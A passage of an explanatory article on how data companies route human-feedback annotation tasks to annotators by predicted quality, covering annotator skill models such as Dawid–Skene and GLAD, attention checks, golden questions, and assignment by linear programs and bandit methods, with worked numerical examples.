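# Routing human feedback tasks to annotators by predicted quality

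## How human feedback is collected and where routing comes in

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgements of a model's outputs, which developers use to train or test the model. Annotators provide this feedback by comparing two chatbot answers, correcting a bad answer or writing a good one from scratch. Many work as contractors for data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. Annotators differ a good deal in what they know and how carefully they work, so a data company has to decide who receives which task. This is called routing, and some companies now base it on a prediction of how well a person will do a given task.

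### From a prompt to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and developers then usually train it further on sample answers written by people. Preference data are used in the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method for statisticians, gives a practical reason for adding this stage, which is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

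The paper's running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response. This kind of task is a preference comparison, and the dataset keeps the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

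Larger collections assign several people to each comparison. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA gathered more than 40,000 comparisons. Two different models answered each prompt. Three to five annotators independently scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and wrote a sentence or two to justify their score. The team then averaged the three closest scores to get a single score for the pair.

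The verdicts go into a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that returns a single number. Training adjusts that number, r, so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change it.

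In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because training can otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. This method, called direct preference optimisation, depends just as much on the annotators' answers.

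The standard fit weights every comparison equally and has no term for the annotator who made it. Suppose response A truly leads by 2, so that 88% of choices should favour it, but annotators press the wrong button one time in ten. The recorded share drops to about 80%, and a reward model fitted to those records will estimate the lead at about 1.4. Such differences between the recorded choices and the answers the data should capture are called label noise. Random errors shrink the estimated differences between responses. Errors in a consistent direction, such as towards longer answers, do more damage because the reward model learns to favour length.

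### The routing loop

On an ordinary crowdsourcing site, companies post small paid tasks, and qualified workers choose among them on a first-come, first-served basis. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) describes task assignment as a change to that market in which the system steers workers towards tasks they are likely to do well. Routing by predicted quality runs this process in a loop.

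1. The company tests or profiles the annotator. It may set questions with known answers, read a CV or hold an interview. At Mercor, according to Fortune (2026), an AI system interviews applicants about their field and staff then review the result.
2. It turns what it has learned into a skill estimate, a number or set of numbers that summarises how reliable the annotator has been so far. One number is often too coarse. In an example from Hettiachchi and colleagues, the same worker has a 0.5 chance of being right on sentiment analysis and a 0.8 chance on classification.
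3. It combines the skill estimate with what it knows about the next task to get a predicted quality: the probability that this annotator will give an acceptable answer to this task.
4. It assigns the task, often to the available annotator with the highest prediction, though other rules are possible.
5. It checks the answer in some way and updates the skill estimate.

Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that if the quality estimates are unreliable, assigning tasks by them will not bring the hoped-for gain in quality. Routing also creates a problem of selective observation. A company sees results only for the pairings of annotator and task it chose, so an annotator who never receives a medical question has no chance to raise a low medical score. New annotators pose a related problem, called cold start, because they have no record to base a prediction on.

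The companies treat the matching as central. Scale AI's job advertisement *Product Manager, Contributor Quality and Enablement* (2026) calls finding the right contributors for a specific project the firm's "biggest business problem", and the company says it now uses a model of the fit between contributor and project.

### Screening, routing and filtering

Screening resembles routing and is often used with it, but it happens earlier and determines who may work on a project at all. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. Mercor publicly claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to the Turkish news site Bianet.

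Filtering and weighting happen after the answers are collected. A developer can drop an answer or give it less weight, which can change the result a lot. For example, the HelpSteer3 rule keeps the three closest scores and rounds their average. If five annotators score a pair −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2, the rule records −2, a clear win for the first response, even though two of the five preferred the second.

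Routing happens between screening and filtering, while the work is under way, and this limits how well the data can be checked later. If the developer kept the raw file, an analyst can restore filtered answers and see what changes, but cannot restore answers that were never requested. Routing is also cheaper than filtering because the company does not pay for work it would throw away. In practice, routing can have the same effect as screening, since an annotator whose predicted quality is slightly too low for every open task stays registered but receives no work.

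### What stands in for quality

No company observes quality directly. It observes something easier to record, and the skill estimate takes on the faults of that substitute.

A gold task is one whose accepted answer the company knows in advance. Mixing gold tasks in with ordinary ones gives a quick count of how many a worker gets right. But if a large batch contains only a few gold tasks, workers can identify them by sharing information and then take care only on those. Many kinds of work also have no known answer. Short tests are noisy, too. To work on *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores images by human preference, annotators had to match professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 image pairs. By binomial arithmetic, a person who agrees with the artists 80% of the time in the long run would pass such a test about 63% of the time, and a person who agrees 70% of the time would still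 pass about 24% of the time.

Agreement is the rate at which annotators give the same answer to the same item. Measuring it requires several people to answer each item, but no answer key. Cohen's κ, a common version, discounts the matches expected by chance. Annotators can agree on a wrong answer, most obviously when only a few of them know the subject. Agreement also depends on when it is measured. HelpSteer3 has a very high weighted κ of 0.89, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to having removed outlying answers and items with large disagreements. The figure therefore measures agreement among the remaining answers, not among all the original ones.

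For long written work, where two good answers may have almost no sentences in common, companies rely on a reviewer who passes or rejects each piece. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdsourcing site, turns such decisions into an approval rate that stays with each worker across tasks. Review covers work that the other measures cannot, but the score reflects the reviewer's strictness and knowledge as well as the annotator's skill. A reviewer from outside the field may pass a well-written answer that is wrong. Scale's advertisement lists choosing reviewers as part of the same job as choosing contributors, which is sensible because a poor reviewer distorts the quality estimates of every annotator they review.

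Customer acceptance is the measure most directly tied to payment. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) reports a first-pass acceptance rate of 97%. Acceptance means that the buyer found no reason to send the data back, but it does not identify which annotators did well or establish whether a model trained on the data improved.

All these measures depend on the conditions of the work as well as on the annotator. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same annotators produced better training data for reward models when they had guidelines and information about each task, and better still when they could also consult search engines and language models. A low score may therefore reflect poor instructions, which sending the task to another annotator would not fix.

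### Checkable answers and disputed ones

A computer can check whether code runs by running it. An annotator's accuracy on that question is the share of their answers that match the result, and two companies that measured the same annotator on the same items would get the same number. But a compiler can't check everything annotators are asked about code. For example, Wang and colleagues asked their programmers to judge whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style.

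Careful annotators can disagree about whether a reply is harmful. For example, a parent asks a chatbot how many tablets of a common painkiller would be dangerous for a teenager, and the chatbot gives a figure. One annotator may see safety information that could prevent an accident, while another thinks of the teenager who might be typing the question. To call either of them inaccurate, a company needs a correct answer, which could come from the developer's written policy, the view of most people, the view of those most at risk, or the opinion of a toxicologist. The same annotator could score well against one of these standards and badly against another.

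*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of question. Some have answers that don't depend on what anyone believes, such as whether a medication dose is correct. Others, such as whether a phrase is offensive, depend on what some community holds. On the third kind, reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter. Coyne also sets out three accounts of what annotators are for, and concludes that gold tasks suit a developer who wants annotators to reproduce its own judgements, while agreement between annotators suits both that aim and factual questions. Neither suits an attempt to learn how opinion divides in a population, because the disagreement is part of the finding.

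In 2022, OpenAI selected annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, using 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. Anthropic that year let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor. An annotator with an unusual but considered view of harm would therefore have risked rejection at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

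Many comparisons also have no clear winner. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that about 26% of the annotations were ties in MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. If a skill estimate counts every departure from the "right" response as an error, most of the errors it counts on pairs like these will be due to chance.

### From simple labels to expert work

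These difficulties mattered less when the typical task was simple and another worker was easy to find. Demand has since shifted toward expertise. In June 2025, as it turned to reasoning models and agents, OpenAI said it was pulling back from Scale because it needed more data expertise than Scale could provide (Fortune, 2025). Hadas Gold's CNN report *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (2026) describes an emergency physician who corrects medical answers that could mislead or alarm a patient, and experts who grade responses against criteria they wrote after consulting others in their field.

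Pay rates indicate what a badly placed task now costs. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report that relays Mercor's own compilation, puts pay at $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance. Five independent opinions on an hour-long task would cost $60 to $125 at the lower rates and $375 to $1,000 at the higher ones. Mercor's chief executive also says demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply. When expert tasks get fewer opinions per item, there is less agreement to measure. Experts are also needed to write the gold tasks and review the work.

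The tasks that still need human annotators are increasingly the ones for which accuracy is hardest to define. They are also the tasks on which companies most want to predict who will do well. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or much of coding, developers can train against that check and need fewer human judgments. A financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy has no such test, and AI companies pay professionals to write one, as 科技迷M (2026) recounts in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI to do their own jobs.

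## Statistical models that estimate an annotator's skill

The simplest skill estimate is the share of gold tasks that an annotator gets right. Someone who answers 80 out of 100 correctly scores 0.80, though another 100 tasks would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error of a share p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 0.04, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a narrower interval here, roughly 0.74 to 0.86, which the formula does not support. The paper also points out that an interval this wide can include both acceptable and unacceptable scores, which is true of either interval.

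With only 20 gold tasks, a score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 98%. Narrowing that to five points either side takes about 250 gold tasks, which are paid work but produce no new data. Very short records are even less reliable, since anyone who gets their first three tasks right scores 100%. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record, which turns three out of three into four out of five. Not all software does this. Crowd-Kit's *Classification*, a documentation page for an open-source library of these methods, describes a rule that weights each worker's vote by their share of correct gold answers. The rule requires only one gold task per worker, so a worker who has done just one and got it right has a full vote.

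### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Most items have no known answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records, where several doctors had taken a history from the same patient and recorded different things. Their method estimates the doctors' error rates and the most likely answers together, because either would be easy to work out if the other were known.

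The model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, which is a table with one row for each possible true answer and one column for each answer the annotator might record. For a yes/no question about whether a response is harmful, the matrix might show that an annotator flags 95% of the harmful responses and also 40% of the harmless ones. A single accuracy figure would hide that pattern. Write θⱼ(k, y) for the probability that annotator j records y when the truth is k, and πₖ for the share of all items whose true answer is k. The likelihood of the recorded answers is then

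L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is the answer annotator j gave to item i. For each item, the formula takes every possible true answer in turn and multiplies how common it is by the probability that each annotator would have recorded what they did. It adds up the results for the item, then multiplies across items. Multiplying across annotators assumes that they make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. That assumption fails when, for example, a fluent but false answer fools everyone.

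Fitting the model means finding the values of π and θ that make L as large as possible. The usual procedure, expectation maximisation (EM), starts from the vote shares and repeats two steps:

1. The maximisation step treats the current probabilities of the true answers as if they were correct, and calculates how common each answer is and how often each annotator matches it.
2. The expectation step treats those error rates as correct and recalculates the probability of each true answer.

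Take three annotators, A, B and C, and five yes/no items.

| Item | A | B | C | Share of yes votes | P(yes) after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3 | no | no | no | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The vote shares add up to 2.67, so the first estimate is that 2.67 of the five items (53%) are truly yes and 2.33 are truly no. Annotator A said yes to items 1, 2 and 5, whose shares add up to 2.33, so A's estimated rate of saying yes when the truth is yes is 2.33/2.67, or 0.875. The other rates are calculated the same way.

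| Annotator | Says yes when the truth is yes | Says no when the truth is no |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.875 | 0.714 |
| B | 0.625 | 0.857 |
| C | 0.750 | 0.571 |

The expectation step then estimates the probability that the true answer is yes for each item. On item 5, A and C said yes and B said no. If the true answer is yes, the product is 0.533 × 0.875 × 0.375 × 0.750 = 0.131. If it is no, the product is 0.467 × 0.286 × 0.857 × 0.429 = 0.049. The probability of yes is 0.131/(0.131 + 0.049), or about 0.73.

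Items 2 and 5 both started with two yes votes out of three, but item 2 is now rated more likely to be a yes. The dissenter on item 2 was C, who was also outvoted on item 4, so C's no counts for less than B's no on item 5. In the next round, A's rate of correct yeses rises from 0.88 to 0.94 and C's rate of correct noes falls from 0.57 to 0.48. The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing, a procedure Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". Five items are far too few for a real estimate, but they show how an annotator who sides with the majority early on gains influence over what later counts as correct.

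The starting point also matters because swapping yes and no throughout the model, for the true answers and for everyone's error rates, gives the same likelihood. Starting from the votes leads to the version in which most annotators are mostly right, so if most were wrong in the same way, the procedure would settle on their answer.

A model that estimates annotators' skill can choose a different answer from the majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose category 1 and a more reliable one chooses category 2, which is four times as common. The model gives category 1 a probability of only 0.11. Passonneau and Carpenter also applied the model to crowdsourced judgements of word meanings, with up to 25 annotators per item, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators. The estimated answer had high certainty for most items,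 even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. But the model calculates this certainty by assuming that annotators make mistakes independently, so the certainty is only as reliable as that assumption.

Accuracy against known answers is a harder test. Ustalov, Pavlichenko and Tseitlin (2021), in *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit*, compared the methods on four real datasets. Dawid–Skene beat a simple majority vote on three of them, with gains of about 3 to 8 percentage points, and lost by 1.5 points on the fourth. Estimating skill usually helped, then, but not always. (A later method, CROWDLAB, adds a trained classifier's predictions to the annotators' votes.)

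### Hard items, random answers and game ratings

Dawid–Skene treats every item with the same true answer as equally hard. This is a problem for a company that routes work, because the best annotators may receive the hardest items and then look worse than they are. GLAD, a model from 2009 whose name stands for labels, abilities and difficulties, gives each item a number of its own. In Crowd-Kit's version, for a yes/no item,

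P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

Under GLAD, an annotator with ability 2 working on items of ease 0.5 is right 73% of the time, and so is an annotator with ability 1 working on items of ease 1. Although their raw accuracy is the same, the first would do much better than the second if they swapped items. GLAD can separate ability from ease only when several people answer the same items. If an item has only one answer, a mistake could equally well reflect a weak annotator or a hard question. Estimating ease as well as ability doesn't guarantee better results. In the comparison by Ustalov and colleagues, GLAD beat the majority vote on two of the four real datasets and did worse on the other two.

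Raw accuracy can also flatter someone who isn't reading the items. If 5% of responses are harmful, an annotator who marks everything "not harmful" is 95% accurate. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks* (2011), proposed a score that gives this person zero:

S = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Sensitivity is the share of true yes items the annotator marks yes, and specificity is the share of true no items the annotator marks no. The two add up to 1 for anyone whose answers are unrelated to the item, whatever mix of yes and no they use. The score subtracts 1 from the sum and squares the result, so someone who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of item scores 0.36. For questions with more than two possible answers, the score measures how much the rows of the confusion matrix differ from one another.

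Because S is a square, an annotator who gets every answer backwards scores a perfect 1. Raykar and Yu intend this, since an EM model can detect the reversal and flip the answers. A company that used S for routing would need the same correction, or it would send more work to someone who had misread the scale.

Raykar and Yu also deal with short records. In one of their datasets, half the annotators had labelled 16 items or fewer. They recalculate each score on 100 resampled copies of the data and rank annotators by the lower end of the resulting 95% interval. This keeps beginners from ranking highly because of a few lucky labels, but it makes the cold start harder, because a capable newcomer ranks below a mediocre annotator with a long record.

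Scale AI borrowed rating systems from games to track crowd workers on language and search-relevance tasks, as Ford (2021) described in the talk *Applying Game Rating Systems to Data Labeling*. Scale's summary of the talk doesn't specify which system. The best known is Elo, which comes from chess. In an example from Coding Horror's *Slaying Mighty Dragons*, two players rated 1200 play a game, and the winner moves to 1205 and the loser to 1195. The size of the change depends on how surprising the result was.

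Elo ratings can be applied to annotation by treating each task as the annotator's opponent. Under the standard Elo formula, an annotator rated 1200 has a 24% chance of correctly answering a task rated 1400. If a rating can move by at most 10 points, a correct answer adds 7.6 points and a wrong one subtracts 2.4. The rating therefore accounts for task difficulty, as GLAD does, but it changes after every answer without refitting a model to the whole dataset. It can also track an annotator who improves or gets tired, whereas a Dawid–Skene confusion matrix stays fixed for the whole batch. Elo is designed for two players at a time. Microsoft Research developed TrueSkill to handle more, which would suit items that several annotators answer.

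A rating, like any single measure of skill, combines an annotator's performance on different kinds of work. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly compares scoring chatbot responses from many fields on one scale to giving one rating for chess, Go and poker.

### A reliability parameter for preferences

The Bradley–Terry formula for preference comparisons has no term for the annotator. In their survey of RLHF for statisticians, Liu and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to give each annotator j a rationality parameter βⱼ:

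P(j prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βⱼ(r(A) − r(B))))

If response A's r is 2 higher than response B's, an annotator with β = 1 chooses A 88% of the time, one with β = 0.5 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with β = 0 chooses it 50% of the time. Doubling every β and halving every r would leave these probabilities unchanged, so whoever fits the model has to fix the scale, for instance by setting the average β to 1.

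Most training uses one fixed β for all feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β between comparisons according to how reliable the feedback is likely to be, so a comparison with a low β has less influence on the reward model. Other researchers have estimated reliability on public preference datasets such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

One β per person has the same weakness as one rating per person. Liu and colleagues describe some newer models that let β depend on the type of prompt, and others that calculate it from the annotator's characteristics, including demographic background. The second approach would help with the cold start, but a company that used it for routing would be assigning work partly by demographic group.

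A low β also describes only one kind of unreliability. An annotator with a low β struggles with close calls but still gets obvious pairs right, whereas a distracted annotator who sometimes clicks at random gets obvious pairs wrong too. This difference affects what a gold task can detect, and the two 2025 studies below mostly concern distracted annotators.

### Checking whether preference annotators pay attention

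Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study how many answers a company must check to learn whether an annotator is paying attention. In their model, the annotator considers each pair of responses carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. Careful answers also vary. If 70% of the population prefers response A, a careful annotator chooses A with probability 0.7. The company wants to distinguish annotators with η ≤ η₀ from those with η ≥ η₁. For example, it might expect full attention on 95% of pairs (η₁ = 0.95) and penalise anyone who gives it to 80% or fewer (η₀ = 0.8).

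The traditional method is to have an expert label n of the same pairs and count the matches. The count follows a binomial distribution in which each pair matches with probability (1 + c̄η)/2. Here c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), where p and pₑ are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert choose response A. c̄ is close to 1 when both would nearly always make the same choice, and close to 0 when both are about equally likely to choose either response. The paper proves that, if the company knows c̄, comparing the number of matches with a threshold is the most powerful test for this kind of data.

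The formula shows that close calls make it hard to tell attentive annotators from inattentive ones. Suppose the annotator and the expert each have a 75% chance of choosing A on every pair. A fully attentive annotator then matches the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs matches 60% of the time. By the usual normal approximation, telling them apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes about 4,100 checked answers. If the probabilities are 95% instead of 75%, it takes about 190.

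Liu and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the test's error for four preference datasets, assuming the test could use the true preference probabilities, which no company has. Three of the datasets still needed 100 to 500 checked answers per annotator to reduce the error to a reasonable level. The fourth, where most preferences were clear, needed far fewer. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, this could mean checking several hundred of them, and a company with that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead. The figures come from preference probabilities recorded in the datasets or estimated with reward models, not from observing annotators whose attention varied.

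As an alternative, the paper proposes showing an annotator some pairs twice. The two answers match with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ allows for a careful person changing their mind. With δ = 0.1, a fully attentive annotator repeats their answer 95% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs repeats it 86% of the time. It would take about 110 repeated pairs to tell these two annotators apart. The method doesn't require an expert or depend on whether other people agree with the annotator.

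The method assumes that inattentive people answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer response, without reading either, would be perfectly consistent. So would someone who always picks the response on the left, unless the company swaps the order the second time. The model also uses one δ for every pair, although a careful person is more likely to change their mind about a close call.

The same paper works out how checking interacts with pay. It measures how far the company's result falls short of what it would get if it could see the annotator's effort directly. As the number of checks n grows, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a pass-or-fail bonus, and in proportion to 1/n with pay that rises steadily with the measured score. Four times as many checks would cut the shortfall to slightly under half with the bonus and to a quarter with the steadily rising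 pay.

### Choosing golden questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study the pass-or-fail bonus in more detail in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. "Golden questions" is their name for gold tasks. The company uses maximum likelihood to estimate an annotator's effort from their answers to these questions, and pays the bonus if the estimate passes a test.

In an ordinary statistical test, the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as questions are added, because the quantity being measured doesn't change. But an annotator who knows about the test can adjust their effort in response. A more precise test makes it safer to reduce effort to just above the pass mark, where verdicts are least certain. The study proves that, if the bonus is to produce the effort the company wants, the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n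 log n), where n is the number of questions, and that no test can guarantee a faster rate.

The theory implies that golden questions should have clear answers and look like the other questions. To find them, the researchers choose the pairs on which an existing reward model's predictions are most certain. On most of six preference datasets, the model's predictions matched the recorded preferences for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth.

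They then ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Those who got both golden questions right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the participants, the golden questions looked like any other pair. For the other half, they contained an instruction saying which response to select. The researchers measured accuracy on the seven remaining pairs.

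| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of question separated better annotators from worse ones. The study concludes that the realistic questions did this better, but the evidence is thin. Each condition had 45 people, with seven scored answers each. Even if equal numbers had passed and failed, the 4-point difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 5 points.

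Choosing very clear questions also limits what they measure. The two in the experiment had a predicted preference above 99.99%. An annotator with a β of 0.5 would still answer such a question correctly about 99% of the time, while someone who clicked at random on a fifth of the pairs would be right about 90% of the time. On an ordinary pair that a typical annotator gets right 75% of the time, the annotator with a β of 0.5 would be right only about 63% of the time. Golden questions this clear can therefore find distracted annotators but will mostly miss those with poor judgement. Because a reward model chose the questions, passing also means agreeing with a model trained on earlier annotators' preferences.

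### The careful dissenter

Ustalov and colleagues state that Dawid–Skene, GLAD and similar methods assume each task has only one correct, objective label. The β model replaces the correct label with a value for each response, but assumes these values are the same for all annotators. The expert check allows opinions to vary, yet it still scores annotators by how often they match someone else.

Consider two groups of annotators who are equally careful. Everyone expresses their own view 90% of the time and slips the other 10%. The groups hold the same view on 70% of yes/no items and opposite views on the remaining 30%. One group is larger, and with enough votes per item its view becomes the majority label. A member of the larger group matches that label 90% of the time. A member of the smaller group matches it on 90% of the shared items and, on the disputed ones, only after a slip:

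0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The 24-point difference does not come from how carefully the annotators worked. A member of the larger group who guessed on 60% of the items would also score 0.66. If the disputed items are split evenly between yes and no, the Raykar–Yu score is 0.64 for the larger group and 0.10 for the smaller. A Dawid–Skene model with these error rates would give one vote from the larger group more weight than three votes from the smaller group.

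Repeating items would help distinguish the careful dissenter from the guesser who also scores 0.66, whereas more answers of the same kind, scored in the same way, would only make that score more precise. The dissenter gives the same answer twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), and the guesser about 55% of the time. Around 30 repeated items would be enough to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error either way, provided that people don't remember their first answers.

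Questions with checkable answers would also help, because the dissenter should get 90% right and the guesser 66%. The questions have to come from outside the area of dispute, which is hard to guarantee if a reward model trained on the larger group's preferences selects them. The company could also check which topics the mismatches fall on. The guesser's mismatches are spread evenly across topics, while the dissenter's cluster on the disputed ones, where two dissenters agree with each other 82% of the time. A written reason for each choice, which HelpSteer3 already collects, would let a reviewer judge whether an unusual answer came from someone who had read both responses.

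Mapping the full range of annotators' views is harder than identifying one careful dissenter. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that, when annotators have different preferences, pairwise comparisons of responses are not enough to determine how those preferences are distributed. Determining the distribution requires rankings of three or more responses.

Some of this evidence exists only if several people who share the minority view answer the same items, so a company that stops sending work to anyone who scores below 0.70 will never collect it.

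## Theory of task assignment and the limits of choosing the highest predicted accuracy

A company that has predicted the quality of each annotator's work on each task still needs a rule for assigning the tasks. Giving each task to the available annotator with the highest predicted quality can work badly even when every prediction is exactly right, because annotators have limited time. This rule has further problems when the predictions come from short tests or when the answers will train a reward model.

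### Greedy assignment

Suppose a company has one coding task and one writing task, and two annotators who each have time for one of them.

| | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Greedy assignment makes the match with the highest predicted accuracy first, then repeats this with the remaining annotators and tasks. The highest value in the table is Ana's 0.95 on coding, so she gets the coding task and Ben gets the writing task. The expected number of acceptable answers is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Swapping the tasks raises it to 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70. Ana is better than Ben at both tasks, but her lead is 0.15 on coding and 0.30 on writing, so the total is higher when she does the writing.

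The gain comes entirely from the difference between those two leads. If Ana scored 0.95 on both tasks and Ben 0.80 on both, the total would be 1.75 under either assignment. *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2013), a review of the theory, similarly reports that adaptive assignment improves on a fixed plan when the workers and the tasks are both diverse. The best assignment also depends on how serious an error is in each task, and the totals above treat bad coding and writing answers as equally serious. If a good coding answer were worth more than twice as much as a good writing answer, Ana should do the coding task instead.

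Greedy methods remain common because the best overall plan is hard to calculate in advance. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, define the ideal as the sequence of questions and annotators that minimises the combined cost of annotation and the trained model's mistakes. The methods they review instead build a sequence one step at a time.

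*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes methods that choose a question and then rank the annotators for it. It also describes methods that score each pairing of question and annotator, often by multiplying the question's usefulness by the annotator's expected performance. Suppose the most useful question scores 0.9 for usefulness, but the best annotator free to answer it scores 0.6, for a product of 0.54. Another question scores 0.7 and has an annotator at 0.9, for a product of 0.63. A method that scores pairings this way would assign the second question first, even though it is less useful.

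### Assigning a batch under capacity limits

A company that knows its tasks for the day can plan them together. Write pᵢⱼ for annotator i's predicted quality on task type j, and xᵢⱼ for the number of tasks of that type the annotator receives. The company then chooses the x values that

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ cᵢ for every annotator and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = dⱼ for every task type.

Here cᵢ is the number of tasks annotator i has time for, and dⱼ is the number of tasks of type j that need doing. This is a linear program, because the total and the limits are sums of the unknowns, each multiplied by a fixed number. Standard software solves large linear programs quickly. For Ana and Ben it finds the 1.70 solution.

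The calculation also produces shadow prices, which measure how much the total would change if the company had slightly more of something scarce. They offer a simple way to carry out the plan. Suppose Ana and Ben each have ten slots, and there are ten coding tasks and ten writing tasks. Subtracting a shadow price of 0.10 from their coding scores lowers Ana's to 0.85, below her 0.90 for writing, and Ben's to 0.70, above his 0.60 for writing. If each takes the type of task with the higher adjusted score, Ana does the writing and Ben does the coding, which is the best plan for the whole batch. Any price between 0.05 and 0.20 would give the same result.

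Linear programs can also optimise for goals other than accuracy. *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (Bernstein, Karger and Miller, 2012) studies workers paid a small wage to stay on call. Workers qualify for different combinations of tasks, and assigning each worker at random to a task they qualify for can leave some tasks short of people. In one example, random routing supplies workers to one task type at a rate of 1.25 and to another at only 0.5. The paper's linear program instead minimises the highest ratio of arriving tasks to assigned workers, which keeps down the longest waits. It treats everyone who qualifies for a task as equally good at it.

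That program needs an arrival rate for every combination of tasks a worker might accept. Ten task types allow 1,024 combinations. Bernstein and colleagues suggest capping the number of types per worker, and a cap of two would reduce the combinations to 56.

The linear formula has a more basic limit when several people answer the same item. It adds up the annotators' separate scores, but the value of a second opinion depends on who gave the first and how often the two make the same mistake. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a proof that optimally assigning individual questions is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Practical systems therefore look for good assignments without guaranteeing the best one.

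Online primal–dual methods handle workers and tasks that arrive over time by updating a set of dual variables as they appear. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe one such method for workers of unknown skill who ask for tasks one at a time. It assumes that the company can judge each answer immediately, which they say greatly limits its use in practice. The company may not be able to judge a long piece of expert writing until days after it has assigned the next ten tasks.

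### Bandit methods and the cost of learning

So far, this section has taken the scores as given, but a company also learns about its annotators from the tasks it assigns. Bandit methods are designed to balance getting good answers now against learning who could give better ones later. They are named after the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

Suppose a company has 500 tasks and an annotator whose accuracy is known to be 0.85. A newcomer's accuracy is equally likely to be 0.93 or 0.73, so their predicted accuracy is 0.83, and a company that always picks the higher score will never try them. The company could instead give the newcomer 20 tasks, check the answers, and give them the other 480 if at least 18 are right. Otherwise, the known annotator would get the 480. The trial loses 0.4 right answers on average. A newcomer whose accuracy is 0.93 passes 84%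 of the time, and one whose accuracy is 0.73 passes 6% of the time. On average, the company gets about 14 more right answers than if it had given every task to the known annotator. With only 40 tasks, the gain would be about 0.2 right answers, which might not cover the cost of checking.

Johari, Kamble and Kanoria (2016), in *Matching while Learning*, combine this problem with capacity limits. In their model, each worker belongs to one of several types and does N jobs before leaving. The platform knows how well each type of worker does each type of job, but not which type a newcomer is. Their method has three phases:

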